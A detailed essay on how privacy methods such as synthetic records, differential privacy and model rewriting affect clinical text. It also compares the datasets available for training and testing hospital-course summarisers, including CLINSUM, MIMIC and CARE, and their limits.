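A hospital can have a model rewrite its records before training, instead of changing the training itself. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two approaches. Some of the researchers work at OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 was one of the rewriting models.

The researchers generated 5,000 short records of invented patients and added 100 more, each with a made-up drug name such as Mabsartinib. Some of these extra records appeared once in the training data and others up to 64 times. The researchers trained models on the data and measured how readily they predicted the made-up drug for the right patient. They also measured how well the models predicted records that weren't in the training data.

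- Training directly on the records gave the most capable models and leaked heavily.
- Removing identifiers first made little difference to the leaks, because a drug name is not an identifier.
- Private training with an ε of 8 protected the drug names well, even those that appeared 64 times, but the models learned much less. The formal guarantee is almost worthless for a record with 64 copies, so in this case the actual protection was far better than the guarantee.
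- Rewriting gave the best balance when the prompt told the model to replace any rare detail that might identify the patient with a plausible alternative.

Zhao and colleagues report most of their results as rankings, so it is hard to tell how large some of the differences are. Their test also suits the rewriting method, because a drug that doesn't exist is easy to spot as unusual. A real note's identifying details are harder to separate from its medical content.

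In their own example, the original record lists high blood pressure, tooth decay and Mabsartinib. The rewritten one has a new name, birth date and address, and replaces Mabsartinib with imatinib, a leukaemia drug that treats neither condition. If a model rewrote Ruth's summary this way, it would probably replace the porphyria, and might leave her on hemin for gallstones. Rewriting also has no mathematical guarantee, and the rewriting model has to read the original records, so a hospital would need to run it locally or trust its provider.

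Some methods add a privacy guarantee to the rewriting. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, April 2026) compares two of them on 102 Dutch intensive-care notes. Both randomly replace words with others of similar meaning, and a lower ε allows replacements that are less similar. The researchers trained programs on the altered notes to label drugs and disorders and to detect when a drug had caused a disorder. The programs' scores combine recall and precision.

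| Version of the notes | Drugs and disorders | Drug caused the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Identifiers removed by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Words replaced at random, best result | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Language model first, then random replacement, best result | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The best results came from an ε of 512 or 1,024, but Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee weakens above about 10. At an ε of 8, too little of the notes remained to train the second program. Random replacement didn't reliably hide names, and at the weakest settings one method left about three-quarters of the identifying details in place.

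Miranda and colleagues recommend combining the two steps because it was the only approach that left fewer than 10 per cent of the identifying details. GPT-4o alone missed 310 of the 879 details. But the random replacement halved the notes' usefulness, so a hospital might do better to use a newer model, check its output and keep the resulting notes in a secure environment.

### What invented records leave out

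Developers can have a model write notes about rare diseases. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, count this as an advantage because real collections contain so few such cases. But a model asked for a porphyria case will usually write the textbook version. The invented patient Ruth, for example, has the belly pain, confusion and low sodium that an exam question would describe. A program trained on such notes might recognise her but miss a patient whose doctors had for years mistaken porphyria for a psychiatric illness. Poulett and colleagues warn that their synthetic notes tend towards average cases, and Park and colleagues warn that exam questions may leave out unusual ones.

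Privacy methods make rare cases even scarcer in synthetic notes based on real patients. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one person, and careful rewriting replaces rare details. Both therefore remove the cases a hospital might most want a model to learn from, such as that of its only porphyria patient.

Real charts also contain mistakes and gaps, such as a drug that a doctor copies forward after the patient has stopped taking it, or two notes that disagree about an allergy. Synthetic Hospital doesn't deliberately include errors, contradictions or missing information, and its software carries each diagnosis forward into every later note, which real doctors often forget to do. NHS England's team used software to add typing errors by swapping or dropping letters, and gave each invented member of staff a different error rate. But the team had another model correct any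 note that didn't match the planned events, and ran out of time to add patients whose first diagnosis was wrong. A summariser could do well on either set and still fail when it has to decide which of two conflicting notes to believe.

Developers can plant such errors in invented records and, because they know the correct facts, check whether a model catches them. This tests for those errors better than real notes can, but it covers only mistakes that somebody thought of.

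Local habits of writing are harder to invent. Each hospital has its own abbreviations and templates, and some doctors write down suspicions that others would leave out. Language models also introduce patterns of their own. GPT-4o gave nearly every NHS patient a penicillin allergy until the team chose the allergies itself, and doctors who reviewed the notes found them too wordy. Park and colleagues' own results show that style matters. When they had GPT-5.3 rewrite 100 patients' charts with the same medical facts, all four models they retested became worse at finding the relevant sections, by 6 to 14 points out of 100.

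Apartsin and Aperstein report that most studies both train and test models on invented text, so there is still little evidence on how such models handle real notes. The same is true of summarisers trained on consultations performed by actors. A hospital can address this by developing a tool on invented notes and then testing it on its own real notes, on its own computers. The hospital would still need permission to use the real notes, but for far fewer patients, and the notes would never have to leave the hospital.

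## The datasets available for clinical summarisation

Developers who build a summariser on invented notes still have to test it on real ones. For the Brief Hospital Course, they need the notes that staff wrote during a stay, paired with the doctor's account of the stay written at the end. Each pair reveals more about the patient than the summary alone. Ruth's pair would include the nurses' entries on her night of confusion, the reasons for the HIV test and whatever she told staff about her sister's basement. Hospitals have mostly kept such collections to themselves, and nearly all the pairs that outside researchers can download come from one hospital in Boston.

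### Columbia's two million notes

*What's in a Summary?* (Adams, Alsentzer et al., 2021) introduced the task of writing the hospital course from a patient's notes. Its dataset, CLINSUM, contains just over two million notes from 109,726 stays by 68,936 patients at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York from 2010 to 2014. The average stay produced 19 notes totalling about 11,800 tokens, and the doctor's account of it had about 260. The important facts were scattered; the most informative tenth of a patient's notes contained only about half of the medical terms that the doctor used in that account.

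The researchers worked on the notes in a secure environment with an ethics board's approval. They published their analysis but wrote that they could not release the dataset because they had to protect patients' privacy. A year later, *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), which Adams also worked on, described the Columbia data as proprietary, and there is no sign that it has been released since.

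Under HIPAA, Columbia could have removed the identifiers and shared its notes, as Beth Israel Deaconess did with MIMIC. But that takes software, manual checks and people to vet applicants. A leak would damage Columbia, while most of the benefit of sharing would go to other people's research, so a hospital that considers only its own interests will usually keep its notes private.

### A secured room in Japan

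Japan's National Hospital Organization copies the electronic records of 66 hospitals into one archive. The hospitals put up notices explaining how they use records, and patients who object can submit a form to opt out. *Exploring Optimal Granularity for Extractive Summarization of Unstructured Health Records* (Ando, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) used 24,641 cases from the internal medicine departments of five hospitals, each with its daily records and discharge summary. Researchers can read the data only in a secured room at the organisation's headquarters, and can take out only statistics.

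The archive was much larger than the two Japanese collections that earlier researchers had used, which contained 45 and 278 cases. But a notice on a wall is a weak way to inform people, and someone who arrived as confused as Ruth would probably not have read it.

Privacy concerns also limited any marking-up of the archive. Ando and colleagues wanted people to mark where one medical fact ended and the next began, so that they could train a program to split sentences, and they built a separate corpus of 108 cases for this. Ando, Komachi and colleagues (2023), in *Is In-hospital Meta-information Useful for Abstractive Discharge Summary Generation?*, then trained the first models to write Japanese discharge summaries in new words instead of copying sentences. They had three graphics cards, and their model read at most 1,024 tokens of a case, though the average case had 1,728 words. No doctor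 judged the results, because that would have cost too much.

### The Boston sets

After CLINSUM, Adams and other researchers from Columbia and Amazon used MIMIC-III, which other people can access. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* describes the dataset they built from it, which contains 1.38 million notes on 47,553 patients.

MIMIC-IV is newer and larger, but its notes are only discharge summaries and radiology reports. Researchers have therefore made pairs by cutting the Brief Hospital Course out of each discharge summary and using the rest as the input. *MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC* (Aali, Van Veen et al., 2025) describes 270,033 such pairs. *Discharge Me* (Xu, 2024) describes a similar set of 109,168 emergency admissions, made for a competition in which entrants had to write the Brief Hospital Course and discharge instructions from the remaining sections, the radiology reports,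 the main complaint and the diagnosis codes. Both sets require the same credentials and signed agreement as MIMIC, and PhysioNet now blocks users in six countries from some of its restricted datasets.

A task made by cutting up a finished summary is much easier than the real one. The remaining sections usually include the final diagnosis and the medicines at discharge, which the doctor writes at the end of the stay. In Ruth's case they would name porphyria, so a model wouldn't have to work out from six days of notes that the belly pain, the confusion and the seizure had one cause. In MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC the average input is four times as long as the answer, compared with about 45 times in the Columbia data.

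People who reuse a dataset can lose sight of what it contains. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on clinical text, includes a task called MIMIC-IV BHC (brief hospital course) and labels its input a "progress note", meaning a note written during the stay. MIMIC-IV contains no progress notes, so the input is presumably the rest of the discharge summary. A good score on that task is therefore weak evidence that a model could summarise a real chart.

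### Private sets, simulated consultations and journal articles

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a safety check for medical summaries on five datasets that include most of the remaining options. Priv-DS is a private set of 500 hospital admissions, with about 25 notes each, which the team used under an institutional agreement and can't share. ACI-Bench contains simulated conversations between doctors and patients, each paired with a note of the visit. SumPubMed consists of biomedical research articles, with the abstract as the reference summary. The other two come from MIMIC. One contains hospital courses from MIMIC-IV, and the other contains chest X-ray reports in which a model writes the conclusion from the findings.

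Simulated consultations avoid the privacy problem because they involve no real patients. But they are short, averaging 52 sentences in the CARE study, and a visit to the doctor contains much less to summarise than a week in hospital. Journal articles are long enough, but they are written for publication and have few of the repetitions, private abbreviations and contradictions that make a patient's chart hard to read.

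| Dataset | Size | What the model reads | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINSUM | 109,726 stays | Admission, progress and consultation notes | Researchers approved by Columbia |
| Japanese archive | 24,641 stays | Daily records | Approved researchers, in the secured room |
| MIMIC-III pairs | 47,553 patients | Notes from the stay | Credentialed PhysioNet users |
| MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC | 270,033 stays | The rest of the discharge summary | Credentialed PhysioNet users |
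| Discharge Me! | 109,168 stays | The rest of the discharge summary, X-ray and scan reports, codes | Credentialed PhysioNet users |
| Priv-DS | 500 stays | All notes from the stay | The team that holds it |
| ACI-Bench | 123 visits in the CARE study | Transcript of a simulated visit | Anyone |
| SumPubMed | 500 articles in the CARE study | A research article | Anyone |

Of the sets with notes written during a real stay, outsiders can download only the MIMIC-III pairs, whose notes date from 2001 to 2012.

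### One hospital's habits

Researchers keep using hospital records from Boston, the source of the MIMIC databases. *Datasets*, a list that CHAI, an American coalition on AI in health care, provides for people working on discharge summaries, begins with Discharge Me! and then a set of annotated medical decisions from MIMIC-III. In August, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) published a new version of *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, a set of labelled statements from hospital courses that is also drawn from MIMIC-III.

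Testing on a second dataset may not help much if it overlaps with the first. Liu and colleagues used MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC and then Discharge Me! to study what a summariser's vectors reveal about race. Both datasets draw on the same 331,794 discharge summaries, and their sizes add up to 379,201, so at least 47,000 summaries must be in both.

Writing style varies between hospitals, and a model can learn those differences. In a 2023 study, Ando and colleagues told the model which of five Japanese hospitals each case came from. Its score for word overlap with the doctor's summary rose from 10.9 to 13.4 out of 100. Part of the improvement was in symbols such as bullet points and punctuation, which vary between hospitals. A summariser tuned on Beth Israel's notes probably picks up that hospital's habits in the same way, and those habits would raise its score when it is tested on more Beth Israel notes.

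Some models may also have been trained on the test data. Me-LLaMA, which was trained partly on MIMIC notes, could reproduce some of them word for word, so it might repeat part of a reference summary instead of writing its own.

A hospital in Osaka or Leipzig has even less public evidence to help it choose a summariser, because the Japanese data cannot leave the room where it is held and the German corpora lack the daily notes that a hospital course draws on. It can still try a summariser on its own records.

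### Model answers with facts from nowhere

Anyone who trains a summariser on these pairs treats the doctor's summary as the right answer. But doctors also draw on sources outside the notes, such as the drug chart, conversations with colleagues and their own memory. Ruth's doctor may have first recorded the suspicion about the wine in the discharge summary. A model trained on this pair learns to add a suspicion of heavy drinking that isn't in the notes, and after many such pairs it may do the same to another patient.

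*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* measured how often the notes in MIMIC-III support what doctors wrote in the hospital course. Software linked each sentence of the hospital course to at most five sentences in the notes. It counted a sentence as supported if every diagnosis, drug, procedure and test in it also appeared in the notes and the wording was similar enough. Only 41 per cent of about a million sentences passed, and only 60 per cent of the medical terms in the hospital courses appeared anywhere in the notes. One doctor had written that a coughing patient was given Robitussin with codeine, but the linked notes mentioned only an occasional cough. The software probably failed some supported sentences because doctors abbreviate and misspell.

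The choice of notes in the archive explains part of the gap. Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, found that most of the MIMIC-III notes they used were nursing notes, radiology reports and ECG reports, while doctors' notes were much rarer. In their training data, the full discharge summary was longer than all the earlier notes combined (1,803 words against 1,553), so it can't be only a summary of those notes.

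Columbia's pairs were much better in this respect. In its data, 83 per cent of the words in the average hospital course also appeared in the notes, compared with 46 per cent for MIMIC-III. The figures come from separate studies that may have prepared the text differently, but the gap is large. Researchers elsewhere have had to train on the worse pairs because Columbia's were never shared outside the institution.

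### What noisy answers do to a model

The same researchers then tested the effect on summarisers by training one type of model on several versions of the MIMIC-III answers. In one version, they dropped stays whose hospital course had too little support in the notes. In others, a second model rewrote each unsupported sentence to fit the notes, either closely or more freely. The "invented terms" column gives the share of medical terms in the new summaries that the software couldn't find in the notes. Coverage is the share of supported terms in the doctor's account that the new summary included. A clinician rated how well some of the summaries agreed with the notes, from 1 to 5.

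| Answers used for training | Invented terms | Coverage | Clinician's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% | 1.5 |
| Worst stays dropped | 18.4% | 46.9% | 3.2 |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten closely | 3.8% | 54.0% | Not rated |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten freely | 5.6% | 57.1% | 3.5 |

In one example, the model trained on the original answers made up the last four of its six sentences. Removing the worst hospital stays from the training data halved the number of invented terms, but the model had fewer examples to learn from and covered slightly less. Rewriting the answers improved both measures.

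The percentages probably overstate the benefit of rewriting, because the researchers used similar software to choose the rewritten sentences and to score the summaries. The clinician's ratings also suggest a benefit, but they come from one person, who spent four full days rating summaries of ten hospital stays. The researchers attribute the small number of ratings partly to the licence required to read MIMIC. However, the clinician found summaries less coherent when the models were trained on rewritten answers, rating them 2.7, compared with 3.5 for models trained on the originals.

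A more basic drawback of rewriting is that it deletes facts that are probably true, such as the coughing patient getting Robitussin. A model trained on the corrected answer stays faithful to the notes, but the next doctor still doesn't learn about the drug. Fixing that would require a fuller set of notes.

Newer models still have this problem. Adams (2024) found in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* that Mistral and Zephyr, two open models from 2023, were highly prone to inventing medical terms after fine-tuning on hospital courses. General models that are not trained on the pairs may avoid it. In the CARE study, Llama 3.3 summarised MIMIC-IV stays without such training, and about 6 per cent of its sentences lacked support. This is only weak evidence, because the figure counts sentences instead of terms and the model was given a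 nearly finished discharge summary.

Noisy reference texts also distort the scores of models that weren't trained on them. Discharge Me! ranked entries by averaging eight measures, most of which reward similarity to the doctor's text. An entry that left out the suspicion about Ruth's drinking because nothing in its input supported it would lose marks.

The doctors' accounts also leave things out. Adams and colleagues cite a 2007 review in which 33 to 63 per cent of discharge summaries lacked test results, and about 90 per cent lacked any record of what staff had told the patient and family. They therefore call the hospital course a "silver-standard" answer. A model that correctly includes a test result the doctor left out gets no credit for it.

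### Results that outsiders can't check

Private notes can affect results even in a contest on shared data. *UF-HOBI at "Discharge Me!"* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry that came fifth using GatorTronGPT, a model trained on 277 billion words, about 82 billion of them from de-identified notes at the University of Florida's hospitals. The rules allowed models trained on proprietary data if other researchers could access the models in some form. But outsiders can't measure how much the Florida notes contributed by retraining the model without them.

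The Japanese results have a similar problem, though Columbia has offered other researchers less. Ando and colleagues published their code, and other researchers can apply to use the archive, so a second team could in principle repeat the work in the same room.

Access rules also affect which models researchers compare. The Discharge Me! rules repeated PhysioNet's ban on sending the notes to a third party through an API, and referred entrants to PhysioNet's guidance on exceptions. A small team without a suitable contract would find it easier to leave out hosted models, so its results would not cover some of the strongest models a hospital could buy.

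Rodrigues and Lopes compared three hosted models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with two small open models on MIMIC-III, using providers that promised not to reuse the inputs. The hosted models did better overall. However, the open models could read only about 8,000 tokens, so the researchers dropped every stay whose notes were longer than 7,600 tokens, leaving 21,339 of the 47,006 stays. The test therefore excluded the patients with the most notes, whose doctors would benefit most from a summary.

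### How the CARE study mixes its sources

Bedi and colleagues dealt with these limits by combining data under different access rules. Their system marks sentences in a summary that the source may not support, and sentences in the source that the summary may have wrongly left out, so that a clinician can check only those. GPT-5 decided which omissions and errors were real, using the human-written summary as a guide to what was important. The table gives the average source length, the share of important sentences that Llama 3.3 left out, and the share of the source that the system marked for rereading.

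| Dataset | Access | Source sentences | Important sentences left out | Marked for rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC chest X-rays | Credentialed | 8 | 9% | 26% |
| ACI-Bench | Open | 52 | 11% | 29% |
| MIMIC-IV hospital courses | Credentialed | 115 | 49% | 62% |
| SumPubMed | Open | 169 | 44% | 72% |
| Priv-DS | Private | 359 | 61% | 66% |

The summariser missed about one important sentence in nine on ACI-Bench but three in five on the private hospital stays, so a developer who had only ACI-Bench would underestimate omissions. Unsupported sentences were also about twice as common on the private notes, at 8.5 per cent against 4.4. The summariser omitted nearly as much from the journal articles as from the private notes, so a free substitute can show that long documents cause problems, but not whether a model will confuse a drug the patient stopped on Tuesday with one she started on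 Wednesday.

Two clinicians reviewed GPT-5's decisions on 46 documents, all from ACI-Bench and the two MIMIC sets, and they didn't always agree. On ACI-Bench, the system missed 7 per cent of the omissions that one clinician identified and 21 per cent of those the other identified. No clinician reviewed the private set, which had the most realistic data. Bedi and colleagues released their code and prompts, so a credentialed researcher could repeat the work on the other four datasets.

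Every request to a hosted model about the MIMIC or private notes went through a Microsoft cloud service that doesn't keep the text or train on it. Bedi and colleagues also tried checking summaries with small models on their own institution's computers, so that the text wouldn't have to leave. On the private notes, the local models had to mark 74 to 95 per cent of summary sentences for a clinician to check, compared with 23 per cent for the hosted GPT-5-mini at the same safety target. These local models were very small or old, though, and a hospital with better hardware could run a much stronger one.

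The study also shows that comparing notes can link those that probably belong to the same patient. The MIMIC sets that Bedi and colleagues used have no patient numbers, so the team searched for repeat patients by looking for nearly identical medical histories. They found three likely pairs among the 500 MIMIC-IV hospital courses and two among the private stays.

### What would widen the supply

In 2021, training a good summariser took a huge number of example pairs. General models can now write a usable draft without any, so the worst shortage is of realistic tests, which need far fewer patients. For example, CARE's check on omissions guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 15 per cent of wrongly omitted sentences go unmarked in the average document. This requires at least 19 test documents. If the true figure were higher than 15 per cent, the chance that a random document had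 no unmarked omissions would be below 0.85. The chance that 18 documents in a row had none would be below 0.85¹⁸, or 5.4 per cent, which is not quite low enough for 95 per cent confidence, while for 19 documents it would be below 4.6 per cent. Most of the benefit of adding more documents came by 50 to 100.

A hospital could collect that many by asking patients, as Germany's GeMTeX project does on a much larger scale. But a patient who donates a stay for this purpose has to share all the notes from it, whereas each patient in the CARDIO:DE corpus agreed to publish only a single letter. People in Ruth's position have good reason to refuse, and 100 volunteers may not include anyone with a rare disease. A small donated set would therefore be good for catching common mistakes but bad for catching unusual ones.

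Researchers can also run the model where the data is held, as in the Japanese archive. This covers many more patients and keeps the text in one place. However, Ando and colleagues faced limits on annotating the notes and on what anyone could take out. A company that sells a hosted model is also unlikely to install a copy in someone else's secured room. The custodian could ease some of these limits by letting approved clinicians read and mark the summaries inside the room, since a statistic alone doesn't show which mistakes would have harmed a patient.

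Hospitals could also score other people's models on notes that they do not release. The BRONCO150 team already does this on a small scale with its unreleased summaries, and the MIMIC team has held back some records for a similar purpose. Several hospitals could run the same summariser on their own patients' notes and publish only the scores. This would show how well it works outside Boston and, if some of the hospitals were in non-English-speaking countries, in other languages.

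This would require hospital staff to run outside developers' software next to patient records, and developers who submitted many versions could gradually tune them to the hidden test. Scores based on similarity to the doctors' summaries would have the same faults as the MIMIC scores, so clinicians would still have to read a sample. Bedi and colleagues' 75 clinician reviews took about 11 minutes each, which suggests that 100 summaries would take one clinician around 19 hours, and longer for stays with as many notes as those in Priv-DS.

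Shared scoring still looks like the most promising route because it changes the incentives that kept CLINSUM at Columbia. Hospitals that release their notes take a risk mainly for other people's benefit, but scoring a summariser on their own notes lets them see how it performs on their patients before they buy it.
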